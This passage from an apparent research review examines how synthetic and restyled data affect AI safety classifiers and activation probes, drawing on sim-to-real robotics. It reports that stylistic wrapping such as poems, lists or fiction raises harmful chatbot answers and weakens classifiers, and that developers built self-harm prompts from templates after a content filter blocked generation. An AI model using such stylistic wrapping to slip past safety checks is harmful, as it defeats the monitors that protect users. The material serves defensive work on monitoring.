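Whether tone affects the correct label depends on the policy. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes ParaDeHate, a dataset in which a language model rewrites hateful posts as non-hateful ones with the same content. Such a rewrite is meant to change the label for a hate speech classifier, whereas a ruder tone does not change the label for a classifier that looks for questions about chemical weapons. A developer therefore has to decide which features are irrelevant under each policy, just as Garcia and colleagues had to consider what colour meant for their tasks.

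Labelling rules can also mix style with substance. The annotation guidelines in *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, define a prompt as safe if it is informational and unsafe if it requests instructions for harmful actions. That is a sensible way to handle framing, but the guidelines also list phrases such as "step-by-step" and "secretly" as possible signs of an unsafe prompt. An annotator who relies on those phrases may change the label when a paraphrase drops "secretly", even if the request is the same.

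### How label errors become tied to style

Suppose a developer copies each original's label to all its rewrites. Let p be the probability that a message with a given wording is truly harmful, and let q be the share of rewrites in its style whose copied label is wrong. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a classifier trained on unlimited data learns the score

score = (1 − q) × p + q × (1 − p)

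The first term covers harmful messages with a correct label, and the second covers harmless messages with a wrong one.

If q is 10% in every style, clearly harmless messages score 0.1 and clearly harmful ones 0.9. The ranking of messages does not change, so the operator can adjust the threshold and lose nothing. With limited data, the errors would still make learning harder.

The damage is worse when q depends on style. Suppose q is 2% for plain messages and 20% for fiction. A story that is certainly harmful scores 0.80, while a plain message with only an 85% chance of being harmful scores about 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 would still classify the clear cases in both styles correctly, but an operator who needs a threshold of 0.9 to limit false alarms would miss every harmful story.

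Softening causes only one kind of label error, which is harmless text labeled as harmful. Suppose a generator rewrites 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests as fiction, and 200 of the harmful ones become harmless but are still labeled "harmful". A sixth of the 1,200 harmless stories are now mislabeled, which pushes the classifier toward flagging harmless fiction. A test set made in the same way would hide the problem. A perfect classifier would appear to catch only 80% of the harmful stories, and one that wrongly flagged the softened stories would appear to do better.

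A generator's refusals can tie style to the label even when every remaining label is correct. Suppose a generator refuses to write 5% of harmful requests in English and 40% in another language, but never refuses to write a harmless one. If the developer asks for equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in each language and discards the refusals, 49% of the English examples are harmful, compared with 37.5% of those in the other language. The classifier can then use language to help predict whether a request is harmful.

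*CultureGuard* (2025), which describes a multilingual safety classifier, used Google Translate partly because language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text and Google Translate does not. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used language models to translate safety tests into 11 languages. In two of the test collections, 978 of 6,820 translations initially failed automatic checks. Failures in their pilot included refusals, missing messages and badly formatted output. After several more attempts, four translations were still missing.

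### Style as a shortcut

Safety data can contain shortcuts before anyone rewrites it. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that widely used safety datasets rely too heavily on words and phrases with overtly negative connotations, which real attackers seldom use. A generator that starts from such examples can vary their tone without removing those words, which is why McKenzie and colleagues filtered their data for revealing words.

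In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite shortcut, in which a model learns to associate a style with harmless requests. They collected 2,134 harmful queries from seven test sets and used GPT-4o to remove phrases that specify only the form of the answer. For example, "create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". They gave both versions to 36 chatbots, and 32 gave harmful answers more often when the style phrases were included.

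Removing the phrase may have changed the request as well as the style. The remaining text, "Chemical warfare agents", names a subject but does not ask for anything, so a model could reply with a harmless definition. A change in the request is less likely to be the whole explanation, however, because the effect also appeared in a separate experiment with artificial style phrases.

Their training experiments avoid the problem by comparing answers to the same queries before and after training. Xiao and colleagues trained chatbots on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style, such as requests for lists or poems, then tested them on harmful queries in that style. In some runs they added safety examples, which teach a model to refuse. The table shows how much the rate of harmful answers changed for one of the three chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

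| Training style | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | 50 safety examples in the training style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Training the chatbot on harmless examples in any of the six styles, without safety examples, made it less safe in that style. Safety examples in mixed styles were enough for lists and code but not for poems, where the rate still rose by 16.6 points. Fifty safety examples in the matching style prevented the increase in every case. In a smaller experiment, training on instructions in many styles raised the rate less than training on lists or poems alone.

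These models were chatbots, so the numbers may not carry over to classifiers. The result still suggests that harmful and harmless examples need the same mix of styles. For example, a developer who adds thousands of harmless poems to a classifier's training set should also add harmful requests for poems.

### How often rewriting changes the label

Al Sahili and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements for translation. They asked a language model, Gemma-3-12B, to judge 1,213 safety prompts and their translations into 11 languages as harmful or benign, showing it one version at a time. Its judgment of the translation matched its judgment of the English original in 92.6% of cases. Of the prompts it called harmful in English, it called 6.7% benign after translation.

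Much of this disagreement probably comes from the judge, which agreed with the datasets' own labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. On the translations its average agreement with those labels was about 2 points lower. If the judge is equally accurate in every language and its errors are unrelated to the translator's, the size of this drop gives a rough estimate of q:

drop = (2 × 0.887 − 1) × q

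A 2-point drop then implies that about 2.5% of the translations changed the correct label. For Turkish, the language with the largest drop, the figure is about 4.5%. If the judge is less accurate in other languages, the true rates are lower. When given each translation alongside its original, the same judge rated 99.6% as preserving the intended meaning or mathematical content, but Al Sahili and colleagues caution that such judges tend to be lenient.

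Human checks also suggest that translation usually preserves the label. For *PolyGuard* (2025), a moderation tool for 17 languages, three annotators labelled both the English original and the translation of 50 examples in each of 16 languages. Krippendorff's alpha between the majority labels for originals and translations was 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha between annotators was only 0.46, so they disagreed about what counts as harmful far more than translation changed their labels. Seeing both versions may have encouraged the annotators to give them the same label.

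*MrGuard* (2025) reports ratings for synthetic translations on a scale where 0 means that the label changed, 1 that only the meaning changed and 2 that neither changed. The average ratings ranged from 1.75 to 1.98, but an average alone doesn't show how often the label changed. An average of 1.75 could mean that a quarter of the translations changed the meaning but not the label, or that an eighth changed the label and the rest changed neither.

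A translation can read well and still lose the harmful part of a request. The rater instructions in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cite a request to "hotwire a car" that becomes a question about how to start one. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that automatic judges rated 86.5% to 100% of translated requests to tool-using models adequate, depending on the judge and the test. Adequate translations had to keep the requested action, its target and its constraints.

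Paraphrase is the more obvious way to vary style, but there is less evidence on it. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 282 claims rewritten by a language model and found 81.8% consistent in meaning with the originals. This figure does not estimate q, because the claims were not safety data and a change in meaning need not change a safety label. But it suggests that developers should not assume paraphrases keep the meaning.

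Repeated rewriting adds to the risk of changing the correct label, as *Auto-GDA* (2024) points out for systems that check whether a document supports a claim. If each step has an independent 2.5% chance of changing the label, the labels of about 7% of examples will have changed at least once after three steps. This matters for pipelines that sometimes apply several transformations in a row, such as the one behind Constitutional Classifiers.

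One remedy is to label the finished text instead of copying the original's label. *PersonaHate* (2026), a pipeline for generating hate speech data, removes refusals and then has several judges label what remains. Using a single judge as unreliable as the one in the translation study would raise the share of wrong labels from perhaps 2.5% to about 11%. A majority vote of three such judges would be wrong about 3.5% of the time if their errors were independent. But judges are likely to mislabel the same borderline prompts, so voting would help less than this figure suggests.

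*CultureGuard* instead translated each example back into English and kept it only if its safety label still matched the original's. This filter removes many errors, but it can also remove useful examples. In the translation study, a filter that dropped every translation whose verdict differed from the original's would have discarded 0.8% of a set of blatantly harmful requests, but about 10% of XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that closely resemble each other. A classifier needs such similar prompts to learn the boundary between what the policy allows and what it prohibits.

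## Whether realism matters more than variety

A restyled example can keep its correct label and still look nothing like real data. Detectors that Tobin and colleagues trained on unrealistic textures still worked on real photographs, but variety without realism may not always be enough. In later robot experiments, more realistic rendering improved transfer in one project, while more realistic physics made it worse in another. Whether realism helps seems to depend on which details a model needs to find the right answer, and the same question applies to text.

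### Eight levels of rendering quality

Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, tested rendering quality directly. They trained neural networks to estimate the position and orientation of a simple shape from a single colour image. For each of four shapes, they rendered 30,000 training images at each of eight quality levels, then tested the networks on 100 real photographs. They randomized the camera at every level but kept the scenes simple. The shape stood alone, and the researchers knew its colour and the background's colour in advance. The average errors on real photographs were:

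| Level | What the level adds | Across the image (cm) | In depth (cm) | Orientation (degrees) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | No directional lights or shadows | 4.37 | 12.46 | 13.0 |
| 2 | Directional lights | 1.44 | 3.44 | 4.57 |
| 3 | Low-quality shadows | 1.40 | 3.22 | 4.14 |
| 4 | Medium-quality shadows | 0.83 | 2.73 | 3.52 |
| 5 | Some smoothing of jagged edges | 0.70 | 2.67 | 3.34 |
| 6 | High-quality shadows | 0.63 | 2.50 | 3.26 |
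| 7 | Better smoothing of edges | 0.61 | 2.43 | 3.20 |
| 8 | Fine noise that hides bands of colour | 0.53 | 2.38 | 3.08 |

Each step reduced all three errors. Directional lights account for about three quarters of the fall from 4.37 to 0.53 cm, but they add variety as well as realism, because the number, position and angle of the lights varied between images. The later steps, from level 2 to level 8, are a better test of realism, and they reduced the error across the image by a further 63% and the depth error by 31%. Some of the last steps are small compared with the spread of the errors, so the overall trend is more reliable than the order of neighbouring levels.

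Among the later steps, the largest gain came between levels 3 and 4, which Alghonaim and Johns attribute to better shadows. Shadows may help the model find the answer because they show where an object touches the table and which way it is turned.

Realistic images (level 8) take 27.2 milliseconds each to render, while crude ones (level 1) take 8.4. In an hour, a computer could produce about 429,000 crude images, 132,000 realistic ones, or a mixture of 275,000 in which a quarter are realistic. Alghonaim and Johns compared such mixtures under three limits on rendering time. The error dropped considerably once about 25% of the images were realistic, and raising the share further had no consistent effect. Part of that drop may again come from the lights, which level 1 lacks. The result suggests that a developer with a limited budget should make some of the training data realistic and can leave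 the rest crude.

In a second experiment, the researchers rendered every training image at high quality and used a harder test, with 110 photographs of each shape that included unfamiliar backgrounds and objects such as cups, books and candles. Networks trained with both random textures and distractor objects did best. Distractors alone improved position estimates more than textures alone did. Networks trained with plain coloured backgrounds did badly despite the realistic rendering, and so did those trained with real photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, as backgrounds. Even the best networks failed when another object had the target's colour, or when the scene was very dark or cluttered.

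Neither experiment compares crude, varied images with realistic, uniform ones, so they do not show whether realism matters more than variety. They do suggest that the two help in different situations. Better rendering reduced the error when the developers knew what the scene would contain, and variety prepared the networks for scenes the developers could not predict.

### Simpler physics and better navigation

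Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found what looks like the opposite. They trained four-legged robots to reach a goal in an unfamiliar building using a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours. They trained some policies with detailed physics, where the simulator commanded the joints 240 times a second and calculated the contact between the feet and the ground. They trained others with almost no physics. The policy chose a velocity once a second, and the simulator moved the robot straight to where that velocity would take it, unless something was in the way.

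The team then tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each type of training. Policies trained with simple physics reached the goal in every run. Those trained with detailed physics reached it in 40% of runs when trained in one simulator and in about two thirds when trained in another. They also came within 20 cm of an obstacle more often, on average 41 and 13 times per run, compared with three times for policies trained with simple physics.

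Truong and colleagues give two reasons. Simple physics is faster to compute. In a separate comparison, policies trained with it gained ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. A policy can also learn to depend on the errors in detailed physics. One policy trained with detailed physics succeeded in 49.8% of attempts in its own simulator but in only 22.3% when the team moved it to another simulator's detailed physics. The real-world test cannot separate the two reasons, because the policies trained with detailed physics also had less experience.

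This result is compatible with the one on rendering, because Truong and colleagues changed only the physics. All their policies saw the same detailed 3D scans of real buildings. The policy also did not need the physics they left out, since Spot comes with a controller that turns a desired velocity into leg movements. They accept that a robot learning to walk, or to handle objects with its fingers, needs an accurate simulation of contact. They also made their simple simulator a little more realistic. They measured 6,000 differences between the velocities they commanded and those the robot reached, then added similar noise in training, and the efficiency of the robot's routes rose by about five percentage points.

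Realism therefore helps when the model has to use the simulated detail and the simulator gets it nearly right. Realistic shadows, for example, help a network that estimates position. A policy that only chooses where a robot should go does not need the forces on the robot's foot, and simulating them takes time that could have gone into more varied experience.

### Making training images and real images match

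A developer can make real images look simulated instead of making simulated images more realistic. James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* with a method called RCAN, for robots that pick up objects from a tray. They froze a simulated scene and rendered it twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a fixed style with plain colours for the arm, tray and background. A network learned to translate the random version into the plain one, and it then translated real photographs as if they were more random versions. The grasping policy received the plain picture along with the original photograph.

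The researchers compared RCAN with policies trained directly on randomized images. All the policies succeeded in at least 98% of simulated grasps. On real objects that they had not seen before, the success rates were:

| Training in simulation | No real grasps | After 5,000 real grasps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain images only | 21% | 30% |
| Mild randomization | 37% | 85% |
| Medium randomization | 35% | 77% |
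| Heavy randomization | 33% | 85% |
| RCAN | 70% | 91% |

Some randomization was better than none, but heavier randomization brought no further gain. RCAN doubled the success rate while giving the policy an additional, translated picture that was less realistic than a photograph. The translated pictures seem to have helped because they looked alike in training and in use. Variety still contributed, because the translating network learned from randomized images. James and colleagues suggest that this network handled the visual difficulty and left the grasping policy with an easier task.

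The translation sometimes left marks that the robot could not distinguish from a small object in its gripper, so it seldom detected and retried failed grasps. It regained this ability after training on real grasps. With 5,000 of them, RCAN slightly outperformed a system trained on 580,000 real grasps, which had scored 87%. The policies trained directly with randomization also improved greatly, so their earlier training had helped even though it had transferred badly on its own.

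Qureshi, Garg and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *SplatSim* and made the simulation more realistic. They used Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. They identified which blobs belonged to each part of the robot and to each object, then moved them to match the physics simulation. This let them render realistic pictures of movements that no camera had filmed.

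They trained policies on these pictures for four tasks and ran 40 real trials of each. The policies succeeded in 86.25% of trials on average. The reported average for policies trained on real demonstrations was 97.5%, although their four results average 96.25%. The largest difference was in an assembly task, where the success rates were 70% and 90%. But people spent only about three hours collecting the simulated demonstrations, compared with 20.5 hours for the real ones.

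Qureshi and colleagues found variety useful even with realistic pictures. Their renderings had no shadows and showed flexible cables badly, so the team added noise, erased random patches and changed the brightness and contrast during training. This notably improved performance on the real robot.

In *ViserDex*, Bhardwaj, Wilder-Smith and colleagues added variety to the realistic scene itself. They trained a network to track an object as a robot hand turns it, and before rendering each picture they changed the colours of the blobs that make up the scene. Changing every blob independently would have produced mostly noise, so they also changed groups of blobs together. They grouped neighbouring blobs to imitate a shadow or a mark, and blobs of similar colour to imitate a change in one material. In difficult visual conditions, their network outperformed networks trained on conventional renderings.

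According to He and Xu, reconstructing real scenes has largely displaced adversarial image translation, the method RCAN uses. Rendering the reconstructed scenes has also become fast. *GaussGym* (2025) describes a simulator that can run 4,096 environments on one graphics card at a combined 100,000 steps a second while rendering realistic images for the robot's camera. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to use crude images than it used to be, although faster rendering doesn't fix slow or inaccurate physics.

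### What low fidelity means in text

Synthetic text is unrealistic in its own ways. Generators overuse certain phrases and seldom misspell words unless prompted to. They also write chatbot replies that the monitored model would not have written. Whether such details harm the classifier depends partly on how they relate to the label.

Suppose 90% of generated messages and 30% of users' messages contain no spelling mistakes. A developer trains a classifier on harmful messages from the generator and an equal number of harmless ones from users. In this training set, a message without mistakes is harmful with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, and a message with mistakes is harmful with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%. The classifier can therefore use good spelling as evidence of harm. If it does, spelling mistakes will lower the harm score of 70% of the messages from an attacker who types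 like an ordinary user.

If the generator writes equally polished text for both halves, this shortcut disappears, even though the text is less realistic overall. The classifier may still struggle with misspellings that were not in its training data, so the developer has a reason to add some mistakes to both halves.

Replies that the monitored model did not write are a particular concern for activation probes, because the model's activations may differ between text it generates and text it reads from another model or a person. For example, a deception probe could learn from scripted lies that the monitored model would never produce in that form.

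Kirch and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for probes that detect behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. The source of the training replies mattered much more for some behaviours than for others. Changing the subject matter between training and testing generally hurt performance more than changing the source. Their results suggest that a developer who cannot get the model's own replies on the right subject would do better to train on replies from another source on that subject than on the model's own replies on a different one.

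*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a related experiment on language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Part of an oracle's training is to predict the text before or after the point where an activation was taken. The researchers replaced web pages in this task with reasoning written by the monitored model, keeping the amount of training text the same. The average benchmark score, adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.244 to 0.274. They suspect that the continuation of a web page depends mostly on the preceding words, whereas the model's own next words depend more on what its activations represent. The gain was modest, and an oracle has a different task from a safety classifier, so the result is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

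### A classifier matched to its benchmark

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, attribute much of their results to realistic style. Baszta is a small Polish classifier that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its developers noticed that the prompts in their main benchmark, Gadzi Język, were mostly commands, such as "Give a method...", while most of their training text was statements. They used a version of GPT-5 to write harmful commands about crime and sex in the benchmark's style. A content filter blocked about 90% of their requests for self-harm commands, so they built those from templates that combined verbs, targets, actions and contexts.

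Removing all synthetic data from one version of the classifier lowered its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) on the benchmark from 0.633 to 0.472, the largest fall in ten experiments of this kind. Adding random typos, missing Polish accents and disguised letters raised the score of an early version by only 0.01. The two experiments started from different versions, but the contrast suggests that the form of the request mattered more than variety in spelling.

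However, the fall reflects the loss of training data as well as the change in style. The removed synthetic prompts made up about 41% of the training examples on self-harm, a rare category. A fairer test would replace the synthetic commands with the same number of synthetic statements on the same subjects.

Górski and colleagues also point to the F1 score for crime, which rose from 0.675 for a version trained without synthetic data to 0.985 for one whose training data included the synthetic crime prompts. This is weak evidence because 505 of the benchmark's 520 prompts belong to the crime category, so a classifier that flags everything as crime also scores 2 × 0.971 / 1.971 ≈ 0.985. In addition, an intermediate version had already scored 0.985 before the developers added the synthetic crime prompts.

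The benchmark influenced the classifier in other ways too. No benchmark prompt appears in the training data, but the developers imitated the benchmark's style and then chose their best model by its benchmark score. They acknowledge that this biases the result. The benchmark also contains almost no safe text, and thresholds tuned on it made the classifier flag every safe message in another dataset. When the developers tuned the thresholds on a balanced dataset instead, false alarms fell to 5.5%, but macro F1 on the benchmark fell from 0.700 to 0.496.

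A more independent test used Polish prompts from PolyGuard, which the developers had not imitated. Some of these prompts wrap a request in role-play or fiction, and others are plain. Baszta's F1 was 0.570 on the plain prompts and 0.551 on the wrapped ones. Sójka, an existing Polish classifier trained mainly on volunteer-labelled text, dropped from 0.512 to 0.425. Baszta's drop may have been smaller because training on commands helped it recognize harmful requests inside a fictional frame. But the two classifiers differ in other ways, and the uncertainty interval for the difference between the drops just includes zero.

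### Keeping the synthetic examples that look real

A developer with a few real examples can also generate text freely and then discard whatever looks least realistic. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) tried this at Apple in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They kept a synthetic example only if its similarity to real examples with the same label was at least 0.60.

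They tested the filter on ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real conversations with a chatbot. The results show how little additional unfiltered data helped:

| Training data | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---:|
| Original data | 0.49 |
| With 100,000 synthetic examples | 0.59 |
| With 200,000 | 0.58 |
| With 500,000 | 0.56 |
| With 1,000,000 | 0.55 |
| Filtered synthetic data | 0.77 |

The first 100,000 examples raised F1 by 0.10, and the next 900,000 lowered it slightly. Filtering raised F1 by 0.22 compared with the full million. Dataset size cannot explain much of this gain, since the unfiltered set of 100,000 scored only 0.59.

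Realism may explain only part of the gain. A harmless message wrongly labelled as harmful will often be unlike the real harmful ones, so the filter probably removes some label errors along with unrealistic text. The real examples also came from ToxicChat's validation data, so the filter fitted the training set to the source of the test data, much as Baszta's developers fitted theirs to Gadzi Język. The improvement might be smaller on another service's traffic.

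*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) first generates text close to the original data. A language model then rewrites examples, and the system accepts a rewrite only if its embedding is sufficiently different from that of its source. Another language model checks that the label is still correct. The embedding rule is compatible with Ilin and colleagues' preference for text that resembles real messages of the same class, because it is meant to exclude only near-copies of a particular example.

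A similarity filter is riskier for adversarial traffic than for ordinary messages because it measures realism only against attacks the developer has already collected. If a generator produces an example of a technique that attackers will adopt later, the example may differ from all of those attacks, in which case the filter will discard it.

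## Whether the training family contains the real case

A similarity filter can only choose among the examples that a generator has written, so it cannot add a tool call or a very long document if the generator never wrote one. The theory of domain randomization assumes that the real case is in the family of training cases. When that assumption fails, robots that walk well in simulation can fall over in reality, and a classifier that does well on short attacks can miss most long ones.

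### A simulator as a set of possible worlds

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out when a policy trained with domain randomization should succeed in reality. They treat the simulator as a set U of Markov decision processes, each a complete version of the robot's world. The versions differ only in the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, for example because one floor is more slippery than another. One member of U, M*, is the real world. The developer knows every process in U but not which one is M*.

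An episode lasts H steps, and each step pays a reward between 0 and 1. Let V(π, M) be the total reward that policy π can expect in process M. The gap is the reward that π loses in the real world compared with π*, the best policy for that world:

Gap(π) = V(π*, M*) − V(π, M*)

For each training episode, domain randomization draws one of the processes in U, each equally likely to be chosen. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over these draws.

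The largest possible gap is H. If the gap grows in proportion to H, the policy keeps losing reward at the same rate however long the task lasts. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For a set of M processes that are all clearly different from one another, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy from domain randomization satisfies

Gap ≤ c × D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴

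Without the requirement that the processes differ clearly, they prove a weaker bound:

Gap ≤ c × D √(M³ H log(MH))

Here c is a constant and S is the number of states. The diameter D is the most steps it should take, on average, to get from any state to any other with a suitable policy. The separation δ measures how easily the robot can tell two processes apart. For every pair of processes, some state and action must give next-state probabilities that differ by at least δ in total. If a push moves a block with probability 0.9 in one world and 0.6 in another, and otherwise leaves it in place, the total difference is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

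The first bound grows like log³H and the second roughly like √H. When a task goes from 10,000 steps to a million, log³H increases about 3.4-fold and √H tenfold. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy there is a set of processes in which it loses at least on the order of √H, so the second bound's growth with H cannot be much improved.

Both bounds describe how the gap grows but are of little use for estimating its size on a particular robot. With ten processes, a diameter of ten steps and c equal to 1, the second bound exceeds H until the task lasts about 1.7 million steps.

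The gap can grow this slowly only if the policy has memory. A robot that remembers its last few slips can infer that the floor is slippery and change its gait. Without that memory, it may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. A text classifier can adapt in this way only if it can use earlier messages or learn after deployment.

### Failing with the real case in the set

Chen and colleagues also show that including the real world in U is not enough. Their first counterexample shows why D must be finite. A robot has to choose one of ten doors, each leading to a room it cannot leave. In each simulated world, a different room gives one point per step and the others give nothing. The robot cannot tell beforehand which door is right, so it can only guess. In a 1,000-step task, it scores about 900 points less on average than it would if it knew the right door, and doubling the length of the task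 roughly doubles this loss.

In the second counterexample, the real world is too rare in the training set. The robot has two actions. The first always earns 0.5 points per step. The second earns 1 point in one world and less than 0.25 in every other. Suppose there are 405 worlds and the task lasts 100 steps. Trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 points in each of 404 worlds, or over 101 points in total, and can gain at most 50 points in the remaining world. The policy with the highest average reward therefore never tries the second action. If the remaining world is the real one, this policy misses 50 of a possible 100 points. Memory does not help because the policy never gathers the information it needs.

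When a simulator draws friction from a continuous range, U is infinite and the chance of drawing exactly the real value is zero. In that case, Chen and colleagues require a positive probability of drawing a world close to the real one, and they require the policy's reward to change only gradually among such worlds. The probability appears in the denominator of their bound, so halving it doubles the main term.

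### What carries over to a text classifier

Some of these assumptions have a clear meaning for a classifier that labels one message at a time, and others have none:

| Assumption | Meaning for the classifier |
|---|---|
| The real world belongs to the set | The generator writes the kinds of content that users send |
| Training often draws worlds near the real one | Those kinds make up enough of the training data |
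| The robot can get from any state to any other | None, because each message is a separate decision |
| The robot can tell the worlds apart | Limited, because a message usually reveals its own kind |
| Training finds the best average policy | Training finds the classifier with the lowest average error |

The growth rates do not carry over either. With a single decision, H = 1, so √H is no better than H.

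One step of the proof does carry over, because it uses only averages. Suppose that some classifier has an error rate of at most C on every kind of content. The classifier with the lowest average training error must then have an average error of at most C too. A kind that makes up a share w of the training data contributes w times its own error rate to that average, so

error on that kind ≤ C / w

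If C is 1% and tool calls make up a quarter of the training data (w = 0.25), the error on tool calls is at most 4%. If they make up 2%, the limit is 50%. If there are none, w is zero and there is no limit, even if the other kinds of text are written in a hundred more styles.

This calculation assumes that generated tool calls resemble real ones. It also gives only an upper limit, and a classifier may do much better if what it learns from the other kinds carries over. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

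### Errors that no setting can reproduce

Robotics has clear examples of real cases outside the training family. A structural mismatch is a difference between simulator and reality that no setting of the simulator's parameters can reproduce. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, encountered two when they trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to trot and gallop. Their standard simulator carried out motor commands and returned sensor readings instantly, but on the real robot the delay between a command and the report of its effect was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the learned controller. The simulated motors also remained stable under settings that would make real ones oscillate.

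The team trained 100 controllers under each of three conditions: the standard simulator, the standard simulator with random pushes to the robot's body, and an improved simulator with the same kind of pushes. The improved simulator had a more accurate motor model and a realistic delay. From each condition, they chose the three controllers that earned the most reward in simulation and ran each one three times on the robot. All three groups did well in simulation. On the robot, both groups from the standard simulator performed poorly, while the third performed about as well as in simulation. Controllers failed if the simulator lacked either the more accurate motor model or the delay.

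Once the simulator included a delay, the team randomized it between 0 and 40 milliseconds. They also varied properties such as mass, friction and battery voltage. Randomization now narrowed the reality gap further. Across simulated test conditions, the randomized controllers earned less reward on average but were more consistent.

The most reliable controllers also had a smaller input, four measurements of the body's tilt and rotation, while others used the eight motor angles as well. Adding the motor angles improved results in simulation but worsened them on the robot. Tan and colleagues think that with fewer inputs, the readings a controller receives on the real robot are more likely to resemble ones from its training. If so, a developer can improve coverage by giving the model fewer inputs, as well as by varying the training data more.

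Engineers cannot write down an accurate model of some motors. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose 12 joints are driven through springs. They simulated the body with ordinary physics and trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its recent movements. Recording the training data took less than four minutes because they sampled all 12 joints at once, 400 times a second. On data from walking robots, the network's typical error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model of an idealized motor that responds instantly.

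Hwangbo and colleagues then trained walking policies in the same way with three motor models. Policies trained with the idealized motor, or with a detailed set of equations that the team had tuned for over a week, could not take one step on the real robot without falling. The policy trained with the learned model followed joystick commands for five minutes without a failure. Training also randomly varied the robot's masses and joint positions, to allow for errors in measuring them. Such variation can compensate for a mass that is 15% wrong, but the policies trained with the wrong motor model still fell.

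Newer simulators have not removed the problem. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) randomized friction, mass and starting conditions for another four-legged robot, and still had significant trouble with transfer before adding a learned motor model.

Cloth is harder to simulate than a rigid leg. Matas, James and Davison (2018), in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation*, trained a robot arm to handle towels, and randomized textures, colours, lighting, the camera and the size of the cloth. In their simulator, the gripper either passed through the cloth or pushed it away, so they attached the cloth to the fingers artificially. They ran 30 real trials of each task:

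| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fold a towel up to a mark | 86% | 90% within 15 cm, 77% within 10 cm |
| Hang a cloth on a hanger | 77% | 47% |
| Fold a towel diagonally | 90% | 53% within 15 cm, 40% within 10 cm |

The 90% figure depends on a generous tolerance, and only 43% of the folds came within 5 cm of the target. Grasping allowed a height error of about a centimetre, and many failures were missed grasps, so the cloth model does not account for all of the loss. But the robot also crumpled the fabric and could not recover, partly because real cloth was much stiffer than simulated cloth. Matas and colleagues had randomized the cloth's appearance, which could not teach the robot how stiff cloth behaves.

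Randomizing stiffness is an obvious remedy, but the simulator has to remain stable when stiffness changes. *Instant-Fold* (2026), a system for folding cloth, did not randomize cloth physics for that reason. He and Xu expect randomization alone to transfer touch less reliably than vision because simulators model contact poorly. They know of no controlled study that tests this.

Whether a mismatch is structural depends on the simulator. Minitaur's simulator could not represent delay until its developers added a setting for it, after which delay could be randomized like other settings. The equivalent fix for synthetic text is to add the missing kind of content to the generator's instructions.

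### How well one kind of conversation covers another

Checkervarty measured how much a classifier can learn about one kind of conversation from examples of others. The experiments used activation probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a chatbot's reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. There were 14 test distributions, four for each of the first two concepts and six for the third. The high-stakes tests, for example, were chatbot conversations, medical transcriptions, doctor–patient dialogues and tool calls. Four language models generated the training data, and four others supplied the activations.

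For each combination, Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic examples and fitted a curve to the results. It measures how much data a probe needs mainly by the half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe reaches half of its eventual improvement. If AUROC starts at 0.50 and levels off at 0.90, the half-gain size is the number of examples that brings it to 0.70.

On the largest of the four monitored models, the median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. Across 383 curves, the concept and the test distribution together explained 42 to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The generator, the monitored model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. About half of the variance was unexplained, and much of that was noise.

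These shares describe how much data a probe needs, not how accurate it becomes. They also hide a difference between concepts. For instruction following alone, the generator explained 22 to 25% of the variance, slightly more than the test distribution did.

Instruction following might need more data simply because it had six test distributions, or because each of its kinds of conversation is harder to learn. Checkervarty used three statistics to separate these explanations. The detailed prompt had asked for one kind of conversation per test distribution, so probes could be trained on one kind alone, on all kinds together, or on all kinds except one.

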